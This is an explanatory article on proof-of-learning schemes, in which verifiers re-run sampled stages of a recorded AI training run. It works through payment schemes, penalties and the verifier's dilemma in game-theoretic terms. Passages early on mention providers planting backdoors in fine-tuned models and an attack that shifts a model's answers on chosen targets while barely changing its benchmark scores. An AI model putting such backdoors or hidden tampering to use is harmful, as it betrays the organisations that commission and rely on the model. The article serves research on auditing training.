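# Incentives for verifiers who check an AI training run stage by stage

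## How a training run is recorded in stages and checked by re-running some of them

Proof-of-learning is a family of methods for showing that someone trained a machine-learning model in the way they claim. The trained model is a long list of numbers, which gives an outsider little evidence of how it was produced. An outsider could check the claim by repeating the whole run, but this takes as much computation as the original training, which is a great deal for a large model. Proof-of-learning reduces the computation needed for the check. The party that trains the model, the prover, records the run as a chain of stages. Another party, the verifier, re-runs a small sample of the stages and compares the results with the record.

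Re-running even a sample of the stages costs money, so somebody has to pay the verifier. But if almost every run is honest, a paid verifier can report "all correct" without checking, almost always be right, and save the cost of the computation. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a payment scheme designed to make thorough checking the verifier's most profitable choice. The stage-by-stage check described below is their version.

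### Who might need such a check

Organisations that want to adapt an open model to their own data often hire a cloud provider to do it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case, in which the provider might drop some of the data, compute at a lower precision than promised, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) assumes a similar arrangement, in which a client supplies the dataset and the specification, and the trainer must be able to satisfy a third-party auditor.

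Zhao and colleagues have a decentralised network in mind, as do Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025) in *SEDULity*. Such a network runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that its participants maintain jointly. Bitcoin's participants earn the right to add to the ledger by solving puzzles that have no other use, and both groups want participants to train models instead. The network would then pay strangers for training, and other strangers would have to confirm that the training took place.

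*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) is written for a verifier, such as an outside auditor, who must establish which data a developer used to train a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that governments and international inspectors check large training runs against agreed rules, with nuclear inspections as the precedent. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) is written for readers and reviewers of scientific papers who cannot afford to retrain the models in those papers.

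Idle verifiers are a bigger problem for some of these than for others. A government can train, supervise and dismiss its inspectors, but a network that pays anonymous verifiers by the job has little influence over them beyond the payment.

### What gradient descent does, and why it can be repeated

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of examples from the training data and measures the model's error on them, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

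new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on this batch

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of each step. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The method is called stochastic gradient descent, where "stochastic" means that examples are assigned to batches at random.

Training programs also choose the initial weights at random, and many that train on images randomly crop and flip the pictures. These choices can be repeated because computers take their random numbers from a generator that turns a single starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. A second machine with the same starting weights, data, settings and seed can therefore repeat a stretch of training and arrive at the same weights, apart from small rounding differences between chips.

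The second machine can also start from a state saved partway through the run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) observed in *Proof-of-Learning* that gradient descent is a Markov process, meaning that the next state depends on the present state and not on earlier ones. The saved state must be complete. Many update rules keep running averages of past gradients, and a re-run that started without them would diverge from the original. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a scheme by which one scientist checks another's run, therefore saves this optimiser state along with the weights.

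### What counts as honest training

A prover is honest, in the narrow sense used here, if it used the agreed data, followed the agreed procedure and did the agreed amount of work. Both sides need these terms in writing before training begins. In OVIG, the customer publishes the initial model, the dataset, the training policy, the number of steps and anything else needed to replay the run, such as the batch schedule and the source of randomness. Any run that follows these specifications on supported hardware is honest, even though the numbers from two such runs may differ in their last digits. SciCheck lets a scientist experiment freely before posting a "blueprint" for one candidate run. The check covers only that run, not how the scientist chose the settings.

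An honest run can still yield a poor model if the data or settings were poor. Other blockchain schemes test the trained model instead and reward accuracy on a test set. Zhao and colleagues call this proof-of-performance, as opposed to their own proof-of-computation. They object that nobody can say in advance how much work a given accuracy will take, or whether any amount of work will reach it. Accuracy is also weak evidence against tampering. Su and colleagues built an attack that changed a model's answers on chosen targets while barely changing its overall benchmark scores.

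### The basic protocol

Zhao and colleagues first describe the protocol for a verifier whom everyone trusts. The task specifies the data, the model, the initial weights, the settings and the seed, and divides the run into T consecutive stages of equal length.

1. The prover trains the first stage from the prescribed initial weights and saves the result as a checkpoint, W₁. Training continues from there, with a new checkpoint after every stage, up to W_T, the finished model.
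2. The prover computes a hash of each checkpoint, a short string derived from the file. By design, any change to the file changes the string, and finding a second file with the same string is infeasible. The prover publishes the T hashes. They act as a commitment: they fix the checkpoints without revealing them.
3. Only now does the verifier draw α of the T stages, uniformly at random and without repeats, from a private source of randomness. The verifier announces which stages these are.
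4. For each drawn stage t, the prover hands over the weights before and after it, W_{t−1} and W_t.
5. The verifier hashes both files and compares the results with the published strings. A mismatch means failure.
6. The verifier loads W_{t−1}, regenerates the stage's batches from the seed, runs the stage and compares the outcome with W_t. If every drawn stage matches, the verifier reports success. Otherwise the report is a failure and names the stage.

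If each stage costs s to run, the whole run costs M = T × s and the check costs α × s, or α/T of the cost of training. In experiments, Zhao and colleagues divided small image-classification runs into 1,000 stages of one epoch each, and their verifiers re-ran at most 50 stages, or 5 per cent. How large α has to be depends on how much a prover could gain by cheating.

The length of a stage is a compromise between storage and computation. With longer stages, the prover keeps fewer checkpoints, but each stage drawn for checking takes longer to re-run. Choi and colleagues trained a language model of 124 million parameters for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, which gave only 18 stages, so re-running one takes more than 5 per cent of the computation of the full run. They also point out that developers of large models routinely save checkpoints anyway, so the record adds little to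 their work.

### Why the hashes come before the draw

If a prover knew in advance which 10 of 1,000 stages would be checked, it could make up a starting checkpoint for each, train only those 10 stages properly, publish arbitrary strings for the rest and pass with 1 per cent of the computation that honest training requires. A secret draw would not prevent this if the prover had published nothing beforehand, because it could wait for the announcement and then do the same thing. The protocol therefore needs both hashes that bind the prover to all T checkpoints and a draw that nobody can predict until the hashes are public.

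OVIG follows the same order, and Su and colleagues list the unpredictable draw among the scheme's assumptions. SciCheck replaces the verifier's private randomness with a public value that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a ledger.

To save storage, the scientist in Nguyen and colleagues' scheme commits the checkpoints of one epoch at a time, learns which of them the verifier wants and deletes the others. In their tests this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But the total number of draws is fixed, so after the last draw the scientist knows, before committing the remaining epochs, that nobody will check them, and can fabricate them without risk. Nguyen and colleagues identify this flaw and suggest, as one remedy, selecting each stretch of training independently with a fixed probability, so that the scientist cannot predict future draws from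 past ones. They have not yet built this.

### An honest stage can follow a bad checkpoint

Zhao and colleagues count stage t as honest if the prover computed W_t from W_{t−1} by the agreed procedure, even if W_{t−1} was itself the product of cheating. Suppose a prover skips stage 400 of 1,000 by saving W₃₉₉ again as W₄₀₀, then trains correctly to the end. Every checkpoint from W₄₀₀ onwards, including the finished model, differs from what a fully honest run would have produced. But only stage 400 counts as dishonest, because the prover computed each later checkpoint correctly from the one before it. A verifier who re-ran stage 401 from the recorded W₄₀₀ would find a perfect match.

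The definition fits what a verifier can observe, since two neighbouring checkpoints are enough to test whether the first leads to the second. Checking whether the first was itself correct would mean re-running every stage before it, which sampling is meant to avoid. Under this definition, a run is honest exactly when all T of its stages are. The task prescribes the initial weights, so if stage 1 is honest then W₁ is correct; if stage 2 is also honest then W₂ is correct, and so on up to W_T.

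A single dishonest stage is hard to find, however. The verifier detects the skipped stage 400 only by sampling it, and a sample of 50 of the 1,000 stages has a one in twenty chance of including it. Provers who make up hashes for weights they don't have are somewhat more likely to be caught, because each missing checkpoint makes both the stage before it and the stage after it fail the check.

The step-by-step argument also requires each stage to start where the previous one ended. The protocol above ensures this by using one published hash as both the end of one stage and the start of the next. SciCheck records the end and the start separately, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, as described, would let a scientist commit stages from one run and submit the model from another. Checking that each recorded end matches the next recorded start, and that the last end matches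 the submitted model, would prevent this.

### From the largest updates to random samples

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) credits Jia and colleagues with the first formal account of proof-of-learning. They mainly wanted to address model theft. If two parties claim the same model, the one that trained it should be able to produce the intermediate checkpoints, which a thief who copied only the final weights does not have. They also wanted to detect false results when training is spread over many untrusted machines. The verifier would be a legal body in an ownership dispute and the model's owner in distributed training, and Jia and colleagues assumed it was honest and trusted in both cases.

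Jia and colleagues' verifier measured how far the weights had moved between successive checkpoints, sorted these updates by size within each epoch, and re-ran the largest. They reasoned that genuine updates tend to be small, while a forger who has to get from random weights to a stolen model without doing the training will probably leave a large jump somewhere. In their blog post, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), they report that checking the one or two largest updates per epoch was enough against the forgeries they had considered. They mention random selection in the introduction to their paper, but their algorithm does not use it.

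The qualification "that they had considered" matters because a forger can avoid whatever a fixed rule treats as suspicious. Cao and colleagues report that later researchers produced records that passed the check for much less than the cost of honest training, partly because of the margin of error it allowed for inexact re-runs. Zhao and colleagues responded by drawing the stages uniformly at random. A forger cannot then steer the verifier away from a bad stage, and the chance of drawing one depends only on how many there are. However, a single altered stage will probably escape, where a check of the largest updates might have caught it if it moved the weights far enough. Zhao and colleagues accept this because they aim for what they call incentive security, which means that cheating should lower the cheater's expected payoff even if some of it goes undetected. Choi and colleagues, who care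 more about the data than the payoff, use both methods. They pick some stages at random to catch widespread cheating and use unusually large weight changes to choose the rest.

Later schemes also limit the prover's control over the seed. Jia and colleagues treated the prover's randomness as useful because it was a secret that only the true trainer could know. But a prover who can choose it freely can also cheat, for instance by picking "random" initial weights close to those of an existing model. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the seed from a hash of the entire dataset and a short number, which the prover may pick in order to run several experiments. Changing one bit of the data then produces unrelated initial weights and an unrelated batch order. Zhao and colleagues derive the seed from the latest block of the blockchain and the prover's identity. Nobody can know the seed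 before the task begins, so a model trained earlier will not pass. Including the identity stops a prover from passing off a copy of another's run as their own. Zhao and colleagues added it in a revision, after Cao and colleagues objected that the original formula allowed this.

Researchers took longer to stop trusting the verifier. SciCheck assumes that the verifying scientist follows the protocol, and OVIG assumes that most of the committee is honest. Zhao and colleagues dropped this assumption for the individual verifier. In their full scheme, a verifier checks honestly only if it pays, and whether it pays is a question for game theory.

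### Expected utility, best responses and equilibrium

A party's utility here is the money it receives minus the costs it bears. Its expected utility is its average utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A best response is a choice that gives a party the highest expected utility, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which each choice is a best response to the others, so no party gains by changing its choice alone. The equilibrium is pure if every party chooses a definite action, and mixed if at least one chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

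In a small example, a train passenger either pays a fare of 3 or risks a penalty of 12 for travelling without a ticket. Inspecting takes the ticket inspector effort worth 1, and each fare-dodger caught brings a bonus of 5. Each cell lists the passenger's utility first and the inspector's second.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays seated |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger pays | −3, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Passenger dodges | −12, 4 | 0, 0 |

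If the inspector always checks, the passenger does better to pay, since losing 3 is better than losing 12. If the passenger always pays, the inspector does better to stay seated. But if the inspector always stays seated, the passenger does better to dodge, and if the passenger always dodges, the inspector does better to check. Whatever the two choose, one of them would rather switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

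The game does have a mixed equilibrium. If the inspector checks with probability 1/4, dodging costs the passenger 12 × 1/4 = 3 on average, the same as the fare. If the passenger dodges with probability 1/5, checking brings the inspector 5 × 1/5 − 1 = 0 on average, the same as staying seated. Neither can gain by changing only their own odds, and a fifth of journeys go unpaid for as long as both keep to these odds.

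The prover chooses how many of the T stages to train honestly, and the verifier chooses how many of the α sampled stages to re-run. Zhao and colleagues want a pure equilibrium in which the prover trains all T stages honestly and the verifier re-runs all α sampled stages. The earlier game-theoretic schemes they compare against reach only a mixed equilibrium, in which there are always a few cheaters.

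## How many stages must be checked to make cheating unprofitable

The number of stages α that the verifier must sample depends on whether the goal is to catch nearly all cheating or only to make cheating lose money on average. The second goal requires far fewer stages. We assume for now that the verifier re-runs every sampled stage and reports the result truthfully.

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching cheating in a run of 1,000 stages, a verifier must re-run 950 stages if the trainer faked only one, but just 29, chosen at random, if the trainer faked 100. The guarantees of schemes that aim to catch cheating therefore depend on how much cheating there was. Liu and Sharma prove an upper limit on the chance that a record with at least k invalid updates is accepted, whatever the trainer's reasons for cheating. They also attach a fingerprint of the weights to every update, which lets the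 verifier detect a change confined to a few weights without a re-run.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues describe a trilemma in which it is difficult for one scheme to combine perfect security, low overhead and a predictable amount of work. They replace perfect security with incentive security, which only requires that cheating pay less than honest training.

Suppose each of the 1,000 stages costs $1 to run and the prover receives $2,000 for an accepted run. Faking one stage saves $1. If the verifier re-runs one random stage, the prover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the $2,000, an expected loss of $2. One check is therefore enough to make faking a stage unprofitable on average, even though the fake would go undetected 999 times out of 1,000. Dividing the same run into 2,000 stages would halve both the chance of detection and the amount saved by faking a stage, so one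 check would still be enough.

This reasoning predates proof-of-learning. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) applies it to projects that spread a large computation over many participants' machines. A rational participant stays honest if the chance of being caught, combined with the resulting loss, outweighs the gain from undetected cheating. *Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012) calculates how often the owner of a database should check the servers that answer its queries. The owner should check each query with probability G/(2F + 2P + G), where G is the computing cost that a cheat saves, F is the fine and P is the payment for the query. If a cheat saves half the payment and the fine is ten times the payment, the owner needs to check about one in 45 queries.

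### The prover's payoff

A training run has many stages, and a prover can fake any number of them. Zhao and colleagues write ρ for the share that the prover trains honestly. Honest work costs ρM, where M is the cost of the full run. They assume that a faked stage costs nothing and does not make later stages more expensive, which favours the cheater. If the run passes, the prover receives the reward R. If the verifier catches a dishonest stage, the prover receives nothing and pays a penalty of γR out of a deposit. With Q(ρ) for the chance of passing, the expected payoff is

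u(ρ) = Q(ρ) × R − (1 − Q(ρ)) × γR − ρM

An honest prover always passes in this model, so u(1) = R − M. The scheme must make honest training profitable, u(1) > 0, or nobody would take part. It must also make honest training strictly more profitable than any amount of cheating, so u(ρ) < u(1) for every ρ below 1.

The single number ρ covers several kinds of cheating. Zhao and colleagues adapt four types of forgery from Jia and colleagues: reproducing the exact record of an existing model, producing a different valid record for it, producing an invalid record that passes, and producing a record for a slightly altered model. The prescribed seed leaves only one correct result for each stage, so producing anything other than the exact record requires faking some stages, which lowers ρ below 1. Reproducing the exact record saves no computation, so it doesn't help someone who is after the reward.

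Provers may also compete, with the reward going to whoever submits first. Skipping stages then has a second advantage, because it saves time. Let P(ρ) be the chance that a prover who trains a share ρ finishes before all rivals. It starts at P(0) = 1 and can only fall as ρ rises. The payoff becomes

u(ρ) = P(ρ) × [Q(ρ) − γ(1 − Q(ρ))] × R − M × ∫₀^ρ P(x) dx

The integral replaces ρ in the cost because a prover stops work when a rival submits. The prover does the work at point x of the run only if nobody else has finished by then, which has probability P(x). Without competition, P is always 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

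### The chance of passing

To use either formula, one needs Q(ρ), which under a uniform random draw depends only on how many stages the prover fakes.

Checking a dishonest stage exposes it with probability κ. In the basic protocol, κ is 1. In the version with flags, which are stages trained with an alternative seed, κ falls to 1/2 because a cheater can disguise a faked stage as one of two kinds of flag. Each check can be treated as effective with probability κ and as detecting nothing otherwise, so the prover passes if every effective check lands on an honest stage.

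Suppose j of the α checks are effective. The first lands on an honest stage with probability ρ. The verifier never draws the same stage twice, so each honest stage drawn leaves a slightly smaller share of honest stages among the rest. The chance that all j land on honest stages is therefore at most ρ^j. Averaging over the possible values of j, with their binomial probabilities, gives

Q(ρ) ≤ Σ C(α, j) κ^j (1 − κ)^(α−j) ρ^j = (1 − κ + κρ)^α

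where C(α, j) is the number of ways to choose j checks out of α. The expression in brackets is the chance of surviving one check. A prover who fakes a tenth of the stages survives one check with probability 0.9 if κ = 1, and 0.95 if κ = 1/2. After ten checks the chance of passing is at most 35 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second.

### How many checks suffice without a penalty

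Theorem 6.1 of Zhao and colleagues covers the case γ = 0, where a cheater who is caught loses only the reward. It requires a limit on how sharply competition punishes slowness: as ρ rises, the chance of winning may fall at a proportional rate of at most λ, so that −P′(ρ)/P(ρ) ≤ λ. Training every stage honestly is then the most profitable choice if

R > M × ∫₀¹ P(x) dx / (P(1) − (1 − κ)^α)

and

α ≥ the larger of 2(λ + M/R) / (κ × M/R) and 2 ln(T × R/M) / κ

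The first condition sets the reward high enough that an honest prover profits, and profits more than one who fakes everything. The second condition sets the sample size.

In the example, T = 1,000 and M/R = 1/2, and without competition λ = 0. The second term is larger. The natural logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6, so α must be at least 15.2 if κ = 1 and 30.4 if κ = 1/2. The verifier therefore has to check 16 stages (1.6 per cent of the training cost) if κ = 1 and 31 stages (3.1 per cent) if κ = 1/2, not counting any extra re-runs that flags require. Because T enters only through its logarithm, a run of a million stages with κ = 1/2 would need 59 checks instead of 31.

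These numbers are sufficient but much larger than necessary. The logarithm comes from a rough step in the proof. Zhao and colleagues treat every prover who trains between one stage and half the run as if they had the same chance of passing as someone who trained half but paid for only one stage, a combination no actual prover has.

Without competition, a shorter argument gives a sharper answer. The bound on passing curves upwards as ρ rises, while the cost rises in a straight line. The difference between them is therefore greatest at one of the two ends, where the prover fakes everything or nothing. It is enough to make sure that total fakery pays less than honesty:

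(1 − κ)^α < 1 − M/R

If κ = 1, the left side is zero, so one check suffices whenever honest training is profitable. If κ = 1/2 and M/R = 1/2, one check leaves the prover indifferent and two suffice. Thinner profit margins require more checks. If training costs 99 per cent of the reward and κ is still 1/2, seven checks are necessary.

The table gives the payoffs in dollars for the example, using the bound for the chance of passing.

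| Honest share ρ | 1 check, κ = 1 | 10 checks, κ = 1 | 2 checks, κ = 1/2 | 10 checks, κ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 500 | −498 | 625 | −387 |
| 0.9 | 900 | −203 | 905 | 297 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 819 | 990 | 912 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Honesty has the highest expected payoff in every column. With few checks, it beats a small cheat only narrowly, since a prover who skips ten stages gives up $10 of an expected $1,000. With ten checks, a prover does worst by skipping an intermediate number of stages, because it pays for much of the training and then usually loses the reward.

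Zhao and colleagues also tested the provers' side in their image-classification experiments, which used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. There was no penalty, M/R was 1/2, and the verifier re-ran 1, 2, 5, 8, 10 or 50 of the 1,000 stages. The cheats included partial spoofs, in which the prover trains some stages properly and fakes the others. When they compared payoffs for different shares of honestly trained stages, one check was enough to make full honesty the best choice without competition, which agrees with the calculation for κ = 1. With 50 checks, the scheme almost always reached the right verdict. The experiments show that re-running stages exposes these cheats on small models. The payoffs were calculated from an assumed reward and cost, so they don't show how people would respond to real money.

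More checks also give more assurance that the model was trained as claimed. If κ = 1/2 and the verifier makes two checks, an entirely fake run still passes one time in four. This does no harm if every prover wants only the reward, but some may have other motives. For larger samples, Zhao and colleagues show that a prover who fakes more than (2T/α) × ln(1/δ) stages passes with probability at most δ. With 50 checks on 1,000 stages, a prover who fakes 185 or more stages has at most a 1 per cent chance of passing.

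### When provers race each other

The first version of Zhao and colleagues' paper has a worked example with competition. A run has 10,000 stages that cost 1 unit each, κ is 1/2, and the chance of winning is P(ρ) = e^(−ρ), so a fully honest prover wins 37 per cent of the time. Since honest provers often lose, the reward has to exceed about 17,183 for them to break even on average, and Zhao and colleagues set it at 20,000.

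Four checks are too few. A prover who fakes everything always wins the race and passes all four checks one time in 16, which earns it 1,250 on average, while an honest prover earns about 1,036. Theorem 6.1 shows that 40 checks are enough. Zhao and colleagues found that ten were enough, and the payoff formula implies that five would be.

The example assumes that the chance of winning declines smoothly. Cao and colleagues object that if everyone trains honestly, the prover with the fastest hardware should always win. In one illustration, one prover has 40 units of computing power and four others have 15 each. When the fast prover finishes, an honest slow one is three eighths of the way through. P(1) is practically zero for the slow provers, so no reward can satisfy the first condition of Theorem 6.1. They can stay out or cheat, but they cannot profit from honest training. Cao and colleagues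 avoid the problem by giving each prover a separate task, which corresponds to P = 1 in Zhao and colleagues' model.

### What a penalty adds

Theorem 6.2 covers schemes in which a caught cheater also pays a penalty. If honest training is profitable, it is the best choice whenever

α ≥ λ/κ and α > M / (γκR)

The number of stages T no longer appears. A penalty makes heavy cheating unprofitable because a prover whose chance of passing is below γ/(1 + γ) expects to pay more in penalties than it receives in rewards, even before counting the cost of training. For provers above that threshold, the second inequality ensures that each additional stage trained honestly adds more to expected income than it costs.

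If the penalty equals the reward, κ = 1/2, M/R = 1/2 and there is no competition, α must exceed 1, so two checks are enough, compared with 31 under Theorem 6.1. If the penalty is a tenth of the reward, 11 checks are needed. Here too the theorem's bound is higher than necessary. Comparing total fakery with honesty shows that one check would be enough if the penalty equals the reward.

Zhao and colleagues would still like γ to be as low as possible, ideally zero. The prover has to deposit the penalty, γR, in advance so that the network can collect it, and large deposits keep people out. An infinite penalty would deter all cheating but require an infinite deposit.

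Large penalties also endanger honest provers if the check sometimes rejects their runs. Zhao and colleagues assume that it never does. Su and colleagues allow for occasional false rejections, so they require the chance of catching a deviation to exceed the chance of rejecting an honest run. The deposit in their scheme has to cover the training cost that a cheater avoids, the checking committee's pay and any private benefit from cheating.

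*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) shows how narrow the range of workable audit rates can be in a network that pays strangers to run trained AI models and takes a deposit from any worker judged to have cheated. Suppose a worker serves 2,000 jobs a day and the audit wrongly condemns one in every 1,000 honest jobs it checks. The network then has to audit between about 8 and 71 of every 100,000 jobs. If it audits fewer, cheating is profitable, and if it audits more, honest workers lose their deposits too often. If the audit wrongly condemns one in every 100 honest jobs it checks, no audit rate meets both conditions.

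### Cheaters who finish early and try again

The payoffs so far are per run, but a prover who skips half the stages finishes in half the time and can start another task. Cao and colleagues therefore compare profit per unit of time, which is u(ρ) divided by the time the honest stages take.

This changes the answer even when every check is reliable. With κ = 1 and a single check, a prover who trains half of each run passes half the time. In the example, that prover makes an average profit of $500 per run instead of $1,000, but completes two runs in the time an honest prover needs for one. The hourly profit is the same, so one check no longer makes honesty more profitable. With two checks, the same prover passes a quarter of the time, and the expected reward of $500 per run only covers the cost of the training.

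With κ = 1/2 and no penalty, faking entire runs becomes the main threat, because a fake takes almost no time to produce. Two checks are enough to make honesty more profitable on a single run, since a complete fake earns $500 on average and an honest run earns $1,000. But a prover who can submit three fakes in the time an honest rival completes one run earns $1,500 on average.

Cao and colleagues accordingly set three conditions: honest training is profitable, total fakery loses money, and every partial cheat earns less per unit of time than honesty. Their Theorem 1 states that, if honest training is profitable and α is at least 2, the following penalty is enough:

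γ ≥ (1 − κ)^α / (1 − (1 − κ)^α)

For κ = 1 the right side is zero, so no penalty is necessary. For κ = 1/2 the condition becomes

γ ≥ 1 / (2^α − 1)

The formula comes from the case of a prover who fakes everything. This prover passes with probability (1 − κ)^α and gains the reward, and otherwise pays a penalty of γ times the reward. At the penalty given by the formula, the expected gain equals the expected loss, and any higher penalty makes each further attempt a loss on average. The rest of the proof shows that a penalty large enough to deter complete faking is more than enough to deter partial cheating, because the penalty required falls steadily as ρ rises.

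The necessary penalty falls quickly as more stages are checked, from a third of the reward with two checks to 3.2 per cent with five and 0.1 per cent with ten. Theorem 6.1's combination of 31 checks and no penalty does not meet the condition, since a complete fake still has a positive expected payoff. This hardly matters in practice, because a fake passes only once in about two billion attempts. In the example, the cheater would have to submit more than a billion fakes in the time one honest run takes to come out ahead.

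Cao and colleagues then simulated a network of 1,000 equally powerful miners, in groups of 20 provers and five verifiers. They used placeholder tasks of about 1,000 stages each instead of training models, and assumed that a check exposes a faked stage half the time. The simulation can therefore show how delays and repeated attempts affect rewards, but not how reliably re-running a stage detects a fake.

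When five verifiers each checked one stage and there was no penalty, the average reward per unit of time first fell and then rose as the share of work done honestly increased, so provers who faked everything did better than some who did part of the work. Provers must register a new deposit and wait for the next block before each attempt. Without any delay, they could collect unlimited rewards by retrying. In one set of runs with the same block-generation setting, the average time between blocks was as long as 17 stages of training. If that were the only delay, a prover who faked everything and passed one time in 32 would still collect about 1.8 times as much per unit of time as an honest one. With five checks per task, Cao and colleagues consider a penalty of 5 per cent of the reward sufficient, slightly more than the 3.2 per cent their formula requires.

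## Why a paid verifier has reason not to check

The calculations so far assumed that the verifier re-runs every sampled stage and reports the result truthfully. The verifier's dilemma is an argument that this assumption fails when verifiers care only about money. It has four steps:

1. If the checks make cheating unprofitable, no prover who cares only about money will cheat.
2. If no prover cheats, every check ends in "success". A verifier who skips the check and reports "success" therefore sends the same report as one who did the work.
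3. Checking costs money, and the verifier's pay depends on the report, so the verifier earns more by skipping the check.
4. If no verifier checks, cheating becomes profitable again and the condition in step 1 fails.

The ticket inspector in the earlier example had the same problem, with no reason to get up as long as every passenger paid.

### Where the term comes from

Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch, Raghav Kulkarni and Prateek Saxena introduced the term in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015), a paper about Ethereum, a blockchain on which users can also store and run programs known as smart contracts. At the time, participants called miners raced to add the next block of transactions, and the winner collected a reward. Before building on somebody else's block, a miner was supposed to verify it by rerunning all its programs.

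Nobody paid blockchain miners to check the previous block, and checking it delayed them in the race to produce the next one. Skipping the check was risky, however. If the previous block was invalid, miners who had checked it would reject it along with everything built on it, and the careless miner would lose the reward. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Luu and his co-authors named the choice between verifying without pay and skipping ahead the "verifier's dilemma". Luu and his co-authors also warned that the temptation to skip would grow as blocks came to hold more computation. In July 2015, some Bitcoin miners built on an invalid block that they had not checked, and the ledger split for a time.

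Truebit, a company Teutsch founded, credits the paper with challenging Bitcoin designer Satoshi Nakamoto's assumption that everyone in the network is honest. Unlike the miner in the original dilemma, who earns nothing for verifying, a verifier of training runs earns a fee. But the verifier still has reason not to check if the fee is the same whether or not it does the work.

### Pass/fail reports cannot keep both sides honest

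Zhao and colleagues turn the argument into a theorem about a game with one prover and one or more independent verifiers. Each verifier chooses whether to check honestly, bears the cost of that choice and submits a report. A payment rule then determines what everyone receives. Payments may depend on all the reports and on what the prover really did, since a later user might dispute a report and reveal the truth. The rule can therefore fine verifiers for approving a bad run.

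Their Theorem 5.2 has three conditions: verifiers report only "success" or "fail", an honest check of an honest run always ends in "success", and honest checking has a cost above zero. Under these conditions, no payment rule produces a pure Nash equilibrium in which the prover and the verifiers are all honest.

To prove it, suppose that such an equilibrium exists. Take one verifier, and keep the prover and any other verifiers honest. If this verifier checks, the result is "success", and that is what the verifier reports. Write π for the resulting payment and c for the cost of checking. The two options are then worth

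checking and reporting "success": π − c

reporting "success" without checking: π

The payment π is the same in both lines because the reports and the prover's conduct are the same. The verifier does better by c if it skips the check, so checking is not a best response. This contradicts the assumption that everyone was in equilibrium.

The proof doesn't depend on the size of the payments. A higher fee makes checking and skipping more attractive by the same amount. A heavy fine for approving a faulty run is never charged, because there are no faulty runs. Each additional verifier makes the same comparison, and a larger sample raises c, which makes skipping more attractive. The prover's reasons for being honest don't matter either, because the verifier has just as little to find whatever they are.

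### A bounty works only while enough provers cheat

Theorem 5.2 describes a world with no cheating at all. In a real network there may be some, and a bounty for finding it might seem enough to keep verifiers at work. Theorem 5.3 gives a limit on this for the basic protocol. Let v₊ be the most that a verifier can earn by finding a cheat, and v₀ the expected fee when a run passes. If ε is the share of provers who cheat and s is the cost of running one stage, a verifier does strictly best by reporting "success" without checking whenever v₊ ≤ v₀ or

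ε < s / (v₊ − v₀)

A verifier who checks anything at all pays for at least one stage, and finds a cheat with probability at most ε. The expected utility of checking is therefore at most

ε × v₊ + (1 − ε) × v₀ − s = v₀ + ε × (v₊ − v₀) − s

A verifier who reports "success" without checking earns the ordinary fee, v₀. Checking costs s and has a chance ε of earning the bounty, v₊, instead. The verifier is therefore worse off checking if the expected extra income, ε × (v₊ − v₀), is less than s. If the bounty is no larger than the ordinary fee, checking brings no extra income and always leaves the verifier worse off.

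Suppose a stage costs $1 to run and the bounty is $100 more than the fee. A verifier then earns more by not checking whenever fewer than 1 in 100 provers cheat. At a cheating rate of 1 in 200, for example, checking brings in at most 50 cents extra on average and costs at least $1. Raising the difference to $10,000 lowers the threshold to 1 in 10,000, but no finite bounty lowers it to zero. If the scheme deters cheating well enough, the cheating rate falls below the threshold and the verifiers stop checking.

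The real threshold can be much higher, because the proof assumes the best case, in which a single check exposes any cheat. Suppose cheaters fake only a tenth of their stages. One check then exposes a dishonest run with probability 1/10, so the first check pays for itself only if at least 1 in 10 provers cheat. Later checks are worth less than the first, since an earlier one may already have found the cheat, so below that rate no number of checks is worth making.

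The same calculation applies outside machine learning. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) studies services that process transactions away from a main blockchain and post the results there. A result stands unless somebody challenges it, usually within seven days. A successful challenger receives half of the operator's deposit. In one of the paper's examples, looking for errors costs 1/24 of the deposit, so a challenger profits on average only if the operator cheats more than one time in twelve.

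### Checking some of the sample and skipping the rest

A verifier can also re-run part of the sample but report having checked all of it. Zhao and colleagues call this behaviour partially lazy. It can be profitable even when cheating is common, because the first few checks find most of the cheats.

The table continues the example, with a bounty $100 above the fee and a cost of $1 per check. It assumes that one prover in five cheats, that cheaters fake a tenth of their stages, and that checking a faked stage always exposes it.

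| Stages checked | Chance of catching a dishonest run | Expected extra income from the last check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $2.00 |
| 10 | 65% | $0.77 |
| 20 | 88% | $0.27 |
| 30 | 96% | $0.09 |
| 50 | 99.5% | $0.01 |

The last check in each row pays only if it finds a fake stage after all the earlier checks found honest ones. The verifier should stop after seven checks, because the eighth brings in less than the $1 it costs. Even if every prover cheated in this way, the best number of checks would be 22. At a cheating rate of one in five, the bounty would have to exceed the fee by more than $8,700 to make the fiftieth check worthwhile.

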